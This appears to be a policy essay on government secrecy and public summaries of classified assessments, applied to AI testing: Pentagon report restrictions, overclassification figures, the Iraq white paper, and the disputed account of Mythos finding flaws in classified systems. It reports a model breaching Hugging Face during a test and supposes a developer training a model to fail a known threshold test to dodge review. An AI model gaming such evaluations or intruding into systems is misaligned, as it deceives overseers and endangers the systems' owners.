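On 30 July 2026, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports on how well major weapons worked. The Straits Times' *Pentagon restricts access to weapons testing reports* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quoted the department as saying that adversaries could use AI to compile scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check.

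The concern is reasonable in principle. AI can make it easier to read thousands of pages and connect what they contain, so a set of documents that was safe in 2005 may be less safe now. The classification order also supports a limited form of the argument. Officials can classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone, and if disclosing that connection would meet the usual damage test. This is a good standard for judging any mosaic claim because officials must identify the connection. In its published statement, the Pentagon described a type of danger but gave no example of a profile that AI could assemble from the reports.

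The removal also did little to keep the old reports from an adversary. Any foreign intelligence service interested in American weapons had years to download them before the removal. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August because the department had removed only the links. POGO then posted copies. An unnamed official did not deny that the addresses still worked, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* The main effect was to make the reports harder for ordinary readers to find.

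The argument is stronger for future reports, which adversaries do not yet have, but the official would not say whether the Pentagon would restrict those too. The law may prevent it from doing so. *Final Letter on GAO review of DOTE* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, quotes a requirement that the testing office give Congress an unclassified version free of dissemination controls. POGO cites a second statute that requires the Pentagon to publish its reports to Congress on a public website. On 31 August, Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) still described the collection as restricted.

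Critics suspect that officials wanted to avoid scrutiny. The Pentagon had cut the testing office's staff from 126 to 30 and had recently blocked the release of an audit of the F-35 fighter. It had also tried to restrict access to the office's reports before. Officials briefly took them offline after the attacks of September 2001, though they still gave printed copies to news organisations. Under President Biden, officials tried to mark the reports as controlled unclassified information, then gave up after a public backlash. At the 2004 hearing, Kucinich said that the Pentagon had classified 50 recommendations from the office's critical report on missile defence after the report had circulated. These episodes show that officials wanted to restrict the reports long before AI could analyse them, but they do not prove that the AI explanation was a pretext.

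The mosaic argument also has no obvious limit. As AI gets better at combining information, officials could use the argument to justify withholding almost anything. The government made a similar case about computer databases in 1986, when it proposed a new category of sensitive unclassified information. It quickly dropped the proposal after an outcry, according to the Moynihan Commission.

Officials could plausibly argue that AI test reports should be secret because of what they reveal in combination. A long series of reports on different models might show an adversary which American defences AI still fails to break, and therefore where to concentrate its own efforts. But defenders need to assemble the same picture. Shays made this point about terrorism in 2004, when he said that officials should not decide in advance who gets to see one piece of an emerging mosaic. An official who argues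 for secrecy on these grounds should therefore be able to say what the reports would reveal together and why it would help attackers more than defenders.

### How much overclassification is there?

A Secret marking may not be good evidence that an AI finding is dangerous, because officials may often classify information needlessly. Estimates of how often they do so range from 1% to 99%, and none is based on a representative sample of documents.

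The older estimates come mainly from the Moynihan Commission and a CIA study described in Unredacted's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013). Secrecy News (2004) and Government Executive's *Agencies misuse classification authority, managers say* (2004) reported what officials said at the 2004 hearing, and a document hosted by George Washington University (2005) lists more remarks.

| Share classified needlessly | Who said so | What the estimate rests on | Reported by |
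|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10% | The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), for over a decade before 1997 | The supervising office's own estimate | Moynihan Commission |
| About 90% | Staff of two House subcommittees, 1985 | What would no longer qualify under a new system they proposed | Moynihan Commission |
| About 90% | Rodney McDaniel, a former National Security Council official, 1991 | Personal judgement | Moynihan Commission |
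| About 50% | Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, 2004 | An answer under questioning | Secrecy News |
| Slightly over 50% | William Leonard, ISOO's director, 2004 | An impression of decisions that call for judgement | Government Executive |
| 75% | Thomas Kean, chair of the 9/11 Commission, 2004 | The classified material he had read | George Washington University |
| 99% | William Florence, a retired Air Force classification official, early 1970s | An opinion about Pentagon documents, on a strict reading of the rules | Unredacted |

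These estimates did not all measure the same thing. The House staff asked what a better system would protect, so their figure does not mean that officials broke the existing rules 90% of the time. According to *Managing Sensitive Information*, a report by Congress's auditors, Haave's figure also included documents that deserved some protection but were marked too high. She did not give the figure until Shays pressed her, and then said, "How about if I say 50-50?" She added that officials erred on the side of caution and were not trying to hide anything.

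The National Security Archive (2005) pointed out that ISOO's own estimate of overclassification rose from 10% under one director to over 50% under the next. The two directors' different judgements probably explain this better than a fivefold change in officials' behaviour. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 1995 that the department's process was "fundamentally sound". The Moynihan Commission thought that trying to put a precise figure on overclassification might be futile.

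Some of the admissions are still persuasive because they came from people with reasons to defend the system. Haave and Leonard were serving officials. Erwin Griswold argued the government's case for suppressing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but later wrote that there was "massive overclassification", as LLRX records. The Moynihan Commission also found clear examples of overclassification. One intelligence agency had classified a memo about a family day because its signer was under cover, though the agency could have left out the name.

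Other official statistics do not resolve the question. ISOO's annual counts measured how often people classified something, and the 3.5 million for 1995 was a rough extrapolation from samples. One count could represent a single page or a report of several hundred pages. Amey, in *Testimony of Scott Amey about Burdens of Overclassification and Government Secrecy*, puts the system's cost at $16.2 billion in fiscal 2015 and suggests using the rate at which an appeals panel overturned classifications as a rough guide to the whole system. But requesters choose which cases to appeal, so those documents are not a fair sample.

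In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) trained software on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s, using the text and details such as the sender and subject. They then tested whether it could predict how officials had marked other cables. It identified 90% of the restricted cables with fewer than 11% false positives. Classification was therefore fairly predictable, and cables about military operations and international negotiations were especially likely to be secret.

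Officials' classification decisions can be predictable and still be wrong. If officials had needlessly classified every cable about arms talks, the software would have scored well by copying them. When Souza and colleagues examined its apparent mistakes, they found errors in both directions, including unclassified cables that experts with clearances thought would have been highly sensitive at the time. They did not estimate an overall rate of overclassification, and they had not seen any controlled experiment on how often trained officials would mark the same document differently.

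Souza and colleagues found that the text of 22% of Secret electronic cables was missing from the database, compared with 6.5% of less sensitive ones. Many of the gaps coincided with controversial actions by Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state. One missing cable, which survived on paper, recorded President Ford's approval of Indonesia's plan to conquer East Timor. The researchers cautioned that the data could not show why any cable was missing.

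An outsider can reasonably conclude that overclassification is common, but no figure gives the odds that a particular AI document is overclassified. Information about AI may also be harder to classify consistently than information about arms talks was, because officials have fewer earlier decisions to follow.

### What attempts at suppression achieved

Even a justified secret may not last. In 1979 the US government learned that *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked out the design from published material, interviews and visits to weapons factories, much as an adversary would according to the mosaic argument.

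The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. Under the Act, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it counts as classified from the moment it exists, without any official deciding to classify it. A federal judge barred publication in March. While the magazine appealed, other people tried to show that the information was already available, and one found a report with similar details on the open shelves of a government laboratory's library. In September a newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that described the design. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article in its November issue.

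The government delayed the article by about six months, but it also drew far more attention to it and suggested to readers that Morland was broadly right. There is no public evidence that the article helped any country build a bomb, but this is only partly reassuring about AI. A country that understands how a hydrogen bomb works still needs nuclear material and large factories, whereas someone who obtains a working cyberattack may need only a computer.

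The second attempt concerned research on H5N1 bird flu. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. That December a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the work.

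The government had no ready way to give those details only to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them, and Fouchier had already described his work at a conference. In March 2012, after both teams revised their papers, the board voted unanimously to back full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to back full publication of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

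The delay had some benefits. The scientists clarified how dangerous their viruses were, many flu researchers paused similar experiments for about a year, and the US government introduced new rules for reviewing risky research. But as in the *Progressive* case, the attempt at secrecy came after several people outside government already had the information. The physicists who withheld the graphite measurement acted before anyone had published it. Officials who find a dangerous AI method therefore have to act early, and they should expect secrecy to give them time rather than last indefinitely.

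### Whether the United States could classify private AI research

The executive order on classification generally does not cover research that a company does for itself. A company that works for the Pentagon can therefore hold classified AI research while its independent work on the same subject stays unclassified.

A few laws go further. The government reads the Atomic Energy Act as covering nuclear weapons data even when private citizens produce it, as it did in the *Progressive* case. If a company's tester got a model to produce a working bomb design, that output might be "born secret," meaning classified from the moment it was created. The Invention Secrecy Act lets officials order private inventors to keep patent applications secret, but a company can avoid this by not seeking a patent. Export controls can stop a company from sharing unpublished technology with foreigners, as happened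 to Anthropic in June, but they generally exclude published research. None of these laws lets officials classify private AI research in general.

Congress could pass a law that lets the government block publication of AI research. Mark and Scher think the Atomic Energy Act would be a reasonable model, but they expect a serious constitutional problem. An order not to publish research is a "prior restraint", a restriction on speech before it happens. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher consider research classification a sound policy, so they have little reason to exaggerate the obstacles to it.

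The government might meet that test for a method that would let anyone shut down a power grid tomorrow, but it would struggle to do so for a general advance in AI training, whose dangers may depend on years of further work. Courts have also not settled how far the First Amendment protects software. In the 1990s a federal court treated an academic's encryption program as protected expression, but Mark and Scher note that the case set no binding precedent. The *Progressive* case also left open whether "born secret" can bind private citizens, because the government withdrew before an appeals court could rule.

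### Working through one cyber result

In the imaginary test from March 2027, an unreleased model seizes control of a simulated water utility's pumps in 9 of 20 runs. Suppose the model used a real flaw in a common pump controller, and officials asked the company to delay release by three weeks.

The flaw is the most dangerous part of the test items because attackers could use it against real utilities and harm their customers. The tester should tell the controller's maker immediately and withhold the details until utilities have had time to install a fix. If the maker had already published a warning about the flaw, secrecy would protect very little. The rest of the simulated network could stay private for as long as testers plan to reuse it. An NSA official who decides to classify the flaw can put it in a separate addendum, as the classification order recommends, and leave the main report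 unclassified.

Officials can describe the test method in general terms. Readers need to know which tools the model had, how long it worked, whether a human helped it and whether its safeguards were on, because the same result means something very different when safeguards are off. Those facts help attackers little compared with the exact prompts and software, which officials have a good reason to withhold if similar models are already available.

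The result should be public by the day the company releases the model. An earlier announcement might encourage thieves to target the model, though capable adversaries probably assume that leading companies' unreleased models are worth stealing. The company might lose customers, but that is a commercial harm. Officials should publish "9 of 20" rather than "about half the time" so that readers can see how uncertain the result is. With only 20 runs, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds, by a standard statistical estimate.

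Suppose a frontier model were covered, and therefore subject to review, if it succeeded in at least 5 of 20 attempts at a test attack. A developer who knew this threshold could train its model to fail that particular test and avoid the review. Officials could reasonably keep the number secret while they are using it, but they could still say what kind of attack the test measures and whether a given model crossed the threshold. A cleared auditor could check that they applied the same number to every company. Once officials replace the threshold, they have much less reason to hide the old one.

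The policy conclusion is the easiest part to release. Knowing that officials asked for a three-week delay does not help anyone attack a pump. Officials may still want to wait until the fix is available, because an announcement could prompt attackers to look for the flaw. They can publish the decision and the main reason for it while keeping their internal arguments about the delay private. Utilities should hear first, because their staff have to install the fix.

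## Comparing the public version with the internal analysis

When officials publish only the conclusion of an AI test, readers can seldom check it against the internal analysis, which is still secret. On a few other subjects, outsiders can now read at least part of both the public and internal versions. Those cases show what officials tend to leave out when they rewrite an assessment for the public.

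### What to compare

Take the most important sentence in the public version, find the matching sentence in the internal analysis, and check five things:

- Caveats: did the writers keep phrases such as "we assess", which mark a claim as a judgment, and any admission that the evidence was thin?
- Dissents: can readers see who disagreed, why, and whether the dissenters were the specialists on that question?
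- Probability words: is "probably" still attached to the same claim, and do readers know what range of odds it stands for?
- Source descriptions: can readers tell how many sources there were and how close they were to the facts?
- Scope limits: did the writers keep the dates, conditions and assumptions that restricted the original claim?

Additions are worth checking for too, since officials sometimes put in words that the internal analysis lacks. It also helps to keep likelihood separate from confidence, because analysts can think something 70% likely on excellent evidence or on very little. If they have very little, one new report could change their minds.

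Differences between the public version and the internal analysis vary in seriousness. Leaving out detail is simplification if the detail would not change a reasonable reader's mind, and selection if it would, even if every remaining sentence is true. A falsehood contradicts the internal analysis, but it is a lie only if the person responsible knew it was false, which comparing the texts can seldom prove.

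### The Iraq estimate and the white paper

In September 2002 several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The agencies finished the classified estimate about three weeks later, on 1 October. Three days later the director of central intelligence published an unclassified white paper with almost the same list of key judgments. Few members of Congress read the full estimate before voting that month to authorise war, and the public could read only the white paper.

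The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the two documents. Three of the judgments show most of what changed.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper | What readers lost or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical stocks | "We have little specific information", but Saddam Hussein probably had at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | He "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" | Lost the admission that the evidence was thin |
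| Biological weapons | "We judge that" Iraq has some agents and could quickly turn them into weapons | The same claim without "we judge", and with "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" added | Lost the sign that this was a judgment; gained a threat to America |
| Drones | One type was "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents"; Air Force intelligence disagreed | "Most analysts" thought so | Lost the Air Force's reason, which was that the small drone looked built for reconnaissance |

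In the first row, the public version kept the word "probably" but dropped a phrase about the evidence. A reader who checked only the probability words would have found nothing wrong, but the omission made a guess about a stockpile that analysts knew little about look like an ordinary estimate.

The official in charge of the draft told the committee that he had removed "we" only for style. He did not know whether the paper would appear under the agencies' name, and thought readers might wonder who "we" were. But the committee found that a 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". The drafters could have done the same in 2002.

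Officials had a better reason for hiding disagreements between agencies. Most agencies thought that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, but others disagreed. Officials said that revealing one agency's belief that the tubes were for rockets would show Iraq that this was a believable cover story. Yet the white paper disclosed that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, which gave Iraq the cover story anyway. It didn't tell Americans that the doubters included the Department of Energy, the government's experts on nuclear technology.

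The word "most" also deserved more scrutiny than it got. In the classified estimate, "most agencies" included two that collect intelligence but do not weigh every kind of evidence. The four that did were evenly split on the tubes.

The added phrase about the American homeland had some basis in the estimate, where analysts had written that Iraq might attempt such attacks if its leaders feared that the regime was about to fall, or possibly for revenge. The white paper omitted those conditions. An unnamed committee aide said that the officials responsible for the estimate "did not know and could not explain" who had added the words, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

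Most of the changes made Iraq look more dangerous. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, told reporters that they "broke all in one direction", but two made the public version more cautious. The drafters replaced the estimate's claim that the tubes and other purchases were "compelling evidence" of a nuclear programme with a statement that the tubes were "of significant concern", and they added a "probably" to the list of chemical agents that Iraq was making. These exceptions are as consistent with a hurried, careless rewrite as with a deliberate one. The committee concluded that removing the caveats "misrepresented" the agencies' judgments to the public, but it found no evidence that administration officials had pressed analysts to change their views on Iraq's weapons.

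By the tests above, the white paper was mainly a case of selection. Most of its sentences had a counterpart in the estimate, but it left out words that could reasonably have changed a reader's view of how much the agencies knew.

#### When the internal analysis is wrong too

Even an exact public copy of the estimate's key judgments would have misled people. The estimate opened by stating flatly that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". A CIA biological weapons analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that this did not reflect the body of the estimate as well as it could have, and that "we assess" would have been more accurate. A State Department analyst said that the key judgments did not match "the back of the book", which worried him because many people read only the key judgments.

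The body of the estimate also had faults. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports the committee's finding that the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". Some doubt was therefore lost at each step from the raw reports to the body of the estimate, then to its key judgments, and then to the white paper. Comparing the last two documents tests whether the public got a faithful summary, but checking whether the summary was true requires the raw evidence. For an AI finding, that evidence would be the logs of what the model did.

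The public could not make even the first comparison in time to affect the decision, because the government released the estimate's key judgments in July 2003, four months after the invasion. When the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, asked for the whole estimate, the CIA sent 93 pages in June 2004, only 14 of which had any text. The group's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004) notes that nearly all of that text was already public. The CIA also tried to black out about half of the Senate's report, according to Senate sources, but settled for 16%.

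### The British dossier

Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002, drawing on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, Britain's senior body for intelligence judgments. Two weeks earlier, the committee had warned ministers that "intelligence remains limited" and that much of its assessment rested on judgment. Blair wrote in the foreword that the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

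A committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the intelligence in 2004 and published extracts from the secret assessments. The Butler Review found that the dossier's judgments went to the outer limits of the available intelligence but not beyond them. It called the failure to pass on warnings that the intelligence was thin a serious weakness, because readers may have thought the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was. It did not find that officials had deliberately distorted the intelligence.

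The most famous claim in the dossier was that Iraq could use some of these weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Some newspapers took this to mean that missiles could hit British bases in Cyprus. Intelligence officers believed that the report concerned short-range battlefield weapons, if it was reliable at all, but neither the dossier nor the secret assessment explained this. The Butler Review criticised the Joint Intelligence Committee for using the claim in both documents without saying what it was thought to refer to. Comparing the two documents would not have revealed the omission, because the detail was already missing from the secret assessment before anyone began to write the public version.

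### Public versions that kept their uncertainty

The public version of a secret analysis can retain its doubts. In December 2007 the Bush administration released the key judgments of a new intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. The estimate stated "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, but with only "moderate confidence" that it had not restarted it by the middle of 2007. It noted that the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council were less sure than other agencies that the halt covered the whole programme. It also explained what the confidence levels meant and how its judgments differed from those made in 2005. The published judgments weakened the administration's case for putting pressure on Iran, so their release was probably not an attempt to sell a policy.

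Many people still misread the intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear program. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" meant weapon design and secret uranium work, and excluded the enrichment that Iran carried on openly. Enriched uranium is the hardest part of a bomb to get, but the headlines focused on the halt in the weapons program. Two months later, the intelligence director, Mike McConnell, told senators that he would have described the program differently. So it matters where a public version states the limits of its claims, as well as whether it includes them. The rest of the estimate is still classified, so outsiders cannot check how well the published key judgments reflect it.

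The nearest example in AI policy is British. In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public-facing part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, published the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which draws partly on classified intelligence. Its analysts used the "probability yardstick", a scale on which British intelligence staff give each phrase a fixed range. The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) lists the ranges:

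| Phrase | Approximate chance |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The scale matters because ordinary readers would guess some of these numbers wrongly. An analyst who writes "realistic possibility" thinks the odds are close to even, but many readers would take the phrase to mean a small chance. The NCSC thought there was a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve.

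In the public version, the analysts were clear about scope. They covered the use of AI to break into computer systems, excluded influence operations, and warned that "technical surprise is likely". They were less clear about sources, naming four kinds, from classified intelligence to academic work, but not showing which ones supported each judgment. They gave no confidence ratings and recorded no dissent, so readers cannot tell whether everyone agreed. Nobody outside government can say whether a fuller internal version exists or how it would differ.

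The analysts judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were "unlikely to 2027", which on the probability scale means a chance of about 25% to 35%. They dropped this uncertainty in the next sentence, writing that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop". A reader who quoted only that sentence would wrongly suggest that the analysts had ruled out such attacks over that period.

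Because the analysts gave a range and a date, readers can test the judgment against events. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Ten members of Congress noted in a letter, described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, that OpenAI had not known about the breach for roughly a week. It is debatable whether a test that went wrong is the kind of attack the analysts had in mind. Even if it is, it does not prove them wrong, since things with a 30% chance happen often. But a reader could collect all the NCSC's "unlikely" judgments, including those in its January 2024 assessment, which used the same scale, and count how many came true. If many more than a third did, the NCSC's use of "unlikely" would deserve less trust.

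### The shortened assessment of ecosystem collapse

On 20 January 2026, after a freedom of information request from the environmental think tank Green Alliance, the British government published a national security assessment of what would happen if major ecosystems, such as the Amazon rainforest, broke down. Publication had been due in October 2025, but Downing Street reportedly delayed it, according to *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse*, an article from the defence think tank RUSI. At a hearing in May 2026, the chair of the House of Commons' Environmental Audit Committee said that the published text was "effectively the highlights" of a longer report (*National security assessment and COP-17*, 2026).

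The public version keeps more uncertainty than almost any other document in this section. Each of its seven key judgments has a confidence rating, and the writers explain what the ratings rest on. They state that they assessed "a reasonable worst case scenario", which is an important limit on all the judgments. They had only low confidence in their judgment that there was a realistic possibility of some ecosystems starting to collapse from 2030.

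Readers can still compare the summary with the body without seeing the longer report. One key judgment in the summary, marked high confidence, is that every critical ecosystem "is on a pathway to collapse". In the body, the UK government makes this claim only on the condition that biodiversity keeps falling at current rates. In explaining its ratings, the government also gives high confidence to the finding that these ecosystems are degrading, but low confidence to the timing and pathways of collapse. The summary therefore expresses more certainty than the body, as the summary of the Iraq estimate did.

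The material the government left out is known only from a leak. The Times reported that it had seen the longer version, and Murray relayed the details in *Government accused of 'suppressing' report warning of catastrophic climate risks*. The longer version reportedly warned that shrinking Himalayan rivers would "almost certainly escalate tensions" between China, India and Pakistan, all of which have nuclear weapons. It also reportedly covered NATO being drawn into fights over farmland, and migration to Europe that would further polarise British politics.

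Murray's list of what the longer version contained includes the fact that Britain imports 40% of its food, but the published version also gives that figure. Not everything on the list was suppressed, so leaked accounts need the same checks as official ones.

The public version appears to leave out an estimate of when countries might start competing for food. Its key judgments warn that Britain would be unlikely to maintain its food security if collapsing ecosystems led to such competition. According to the leak, the longer version also described this competition as a "realistic possibility" by the 2030s. A supermarket chain or a county council would need to know both how badly Britain would fare and how soon the competition might begin.

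Lieutenant General Richard Nugee, who wrote a climate report for the Ministry of Defence, told the Environmental Audit Committee that a short version can be enough. The ministry never published his 120-page report, but it did publish a short summary that he considered completely accurate, and people acted on it. He thought the ecosystem assessment was already stark enough to act on, though he had no direct knowledge of how officials had produced it. Sarah Redicker, a social scientist at the University of Exeter, wanted to see the evidence for the stronger claims about impacts and dates. Georgina Chandler of the Zoological Society of London pointed out that nobody can know whether a summary matches a report they have not seen.

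Nugee could vouch for his own summary because he had written the report behind it. Outsiders have no equivalent author to rely on for the ecosystem assessment. The committee had asked to read the longer version in confidence, which would have been an easy way to check the public version against it without publishing anything. The government was still considering the request in May. In August, Green Alliance's *Biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security* (2026) was still urging MPs to ask ministers either to publish the full assessment or to explain why not.

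The government may have had a fair reason for some of the cuts, since a public prediction about three nuclear powers could damage relations with all of them. That reason would not justify cutting a date for food shortages. If the leak is accurate, the cuts were selective and made the danger look milder, whereas the Iraq white paper made the danger look more certain. Readers therefore cannot correct for secrecy by always assuming that things are worse, or better, than officials say.

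Ministers' descriptions of a public version need checking as well. In June the environment minister Mary Creagh told the Commons that the assessment "does not make predictions", according to Westminster Brief's *Global Biodiversity Loss and Ecosystem Collapse* (2026). She was right that a worst-case study differs from a forecast of what will probably happen. But the assessment gave odds and dates for the collapse of named ecosystems, which most people would call predictions.

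### Whether Mythos broke into classified systems

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a Senate banking committee hearing that an AI model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He was referring to Anthropic's Mythos, and he said the information came from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. As vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Warner was in a position to hear such things. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* notes that he was also arguing for mandatory tests of AI models before release. A dramatic example helped his case.

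Later that month, an unnamed US official gave a narrower account in the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the test together. The official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

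The choice of verb matters most here because finding a flaw is different from using it to break in. Both accounts could still be largely true. Mythos might have found the flaws within hours and used them to get in a few days later, in which case Warner merged two steps. The official did not deny that it got in eventually. Alternatively, Mythos may never have gotten into anything, and Warner may have misunderstood Rudd or exaggerated.

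Neither man's position shows which account is more reliable. Warner spoke on the record and named his source, but he was repeating a conversation. The official may have had first-hand knowledge of the test or may have been repeating someone else. Officials also have a motive to understate the weakness of their own secret networks, and Warner had a motive to overstate it.

Warner's quotation became less accurate as it spread. Shashank Joshi, who quoted it in The Economist, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take it literally and that he should have added caveats. He inferred that the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions". *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems*, in Tom's Hardware, presented this inference as fact. It also changed "our classified systems" to the NSA's systems, dated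 the test to 11 June, which is when Warner spoke, and suggested that the test explained the restrictions the government placed on Anthropic's models the next day. Neither Warner's statement nor the official's account supports that date or that link.

Social media users went further and claimed that the NSA had confirmed a breach, though the agency had confirmed nothing. The original statements by Warner and the official are better evidence about the episode than later versions, which derive from them.

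While the test record is sealed, outsiders cannot find out:

- how many systems the testers tried, and how many Mythos got into
- whether it exploited the flaws or only found them, and how long each step took
- whether the testers let it start from inside the networks
- how much human experts and other software contributed
- which version of Mythos they used.

The third question may matter most to the public. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so a model that starts inside is already past the main defence. If the testers gave Mythos that access, the result is mainly a warning about spies and careless insiders. The result is far more alarming if Mythos got in from outside on its own.

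The NSA could answer most of these questions in two or three sentences without naming a system or describing a flaw. Even a bare count would tell an adversary something about how weak the networks were at the time, but Warner has already said "almost all", and a more precise number would add little once the agency has fixed the flaws.

Until then, Warner's statement could belong in any of the three categories. It was a simplification if Mythos did get into most of the systems but took a little longer than he said. It was selective if Mythos succeeded only because the testers let it in, since he reported only the striking half of the result. It was false if Mythos found flaws but never used them, though he may have believed it. Anyone citing the test can most safely write that an official said Mythos had found vulnerabilities in sensitive government systems within hours, and that a senator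 gave a more serious account, which no agency has confirmed.

### The president's "hoax" remark

In mid-September President Trump wrote on his social media site that fears about AI were a "hoax", according to FedScoop. But Executive Order 14409, which he signed in June, has "security" in its title and sets up the NSA's classified cyber benchmark. His Commerce Department had also restricted two Anthropic models on national security grounds, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* had reported in May that a growing number of his officials took AI safety concerns seriously.

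If Trump meant every fear about AI, his order contradicts him, because a government wouldn't build a secret test for a danger it thought was made up. But he may have meant something narrower. A former Anthropic researcher had just accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives", and Trump could find that claim absurd and still believe that AI helps hackers. The order's cyber benchmark doesn't show what the government thinks about larger disasters.

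The order is a better guide to policy than the post because officials have to carry it out. It is weaker as evidence of the size of the risk. It shows that officials thought the danger was worth measuring, but readers would need the sealed results to learn what they found. There is also no sign that the president took the word "hoax" from an internal assessment, so it is better read as his opinion than as evidence that analysts examined the fears and dismissed them.

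## Judging silence and selective release

Governments often publish nothing about an AI model, which leaves readers no public version to compare with other evidence. Readers can sometimes take this silence as a bad sign, on the reasoning that officials would have announced good news. Economists have studied when that inference is sound, mostly by looking at salesmen and company managers, and found that it depends largely on whether outsiders know the information exists.

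### Why silence can look like bad news

The classic argument comes from the economists Sanford Grossman, in a 1981 article on product warranties, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose a testing unit grades AI models from A (harmless) to E (dangerous), and everyone knows it has graded a particular model. The unit's officials want the model to look safe. They can withhold the grade but cannot lie about it.

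Officials will publish a model's grade if it is an A, so readers can infer that an unpublished grade is a B at best. That gives officials with a B a reason to publish too, because otherwise readers will group their model with the Cs, Ds and Es. The same reasoning then applies to a C and a D, until only an E goes unpublished and readers can infer the grade from the silence. Economists call this "unravelling".

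Milgrom proved the point for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but not misstate them. The salesman never sends a report that makes the product look worse than it is, because he could show all the facts instead. A buyer who understands the salesman's habits is right on average, so if some reports made the product look better than it is, others would have to make it look worse. Since no report makes it look worse, none can make it look better, and the buyer learns everything relevant to the purchase. He reads reports with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything missing is very unfavourable.

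The argument needs strong assumptions. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list two: the market knows that the manager always has the information, and disclosure costs nothing. Milgrom adds a third, that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

These conditions seldom hold for government tests of AI. Publishing a dangerous method does harm, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid officials to publish even a harmless result. The argument fits best when everyone knows that a test took place, the result would be safe to release, and officials want to reassure people.

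### When outsiders cannot tell whether a test took place

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change a company's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation is that managers sometimes have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* sets out the logic for sellers. A buyer who hears nothing can no longer assume the worst, because the seller may not know anything. Sellers with sufficiently bad news can therefore stay silent, and buyers cannot tell them apart from sellers who have no news. Sellers with better news still disclose it so that buyers don't mistake them for those withholding bad news.

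In American AI policy, participation in a review can stay secret, so an outsider often can't tell whether a result was withheld or no test was run.

### Putting a number on silence

Suppose a company releases a new model, and readers want to know whether it could take over a water utility's controls. They initially think there is a 20% chance that a sound test would show that it could, which would be a severe finding, and a 70% chance that the government ran the test. Officials publish reassuring results but not severe ones, and weeks later they have published no result for this model.

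Imagine 100 such models. Twenty are dangerous, and officials say nothing about any of them, tested or not. Of the 80 safe models, officials test 56 and publish the good news, while the other 24 go untested. That leaves 44 models with no published result, 20 of them dangerous:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.20 / 0.44, or about 45%

Given the silence, a severe finding is more than twice as likely as before. But the 45% figure is the chance that the model is dangerous, whether or not anyone in government knows it. Officials have a severe result in hand for only 14 of the 44 models, or 32%, because they never tested the other six dangerous ones. A journalist who writes that the government is hiding a dangerous result therefore has a 32% chance of being right.

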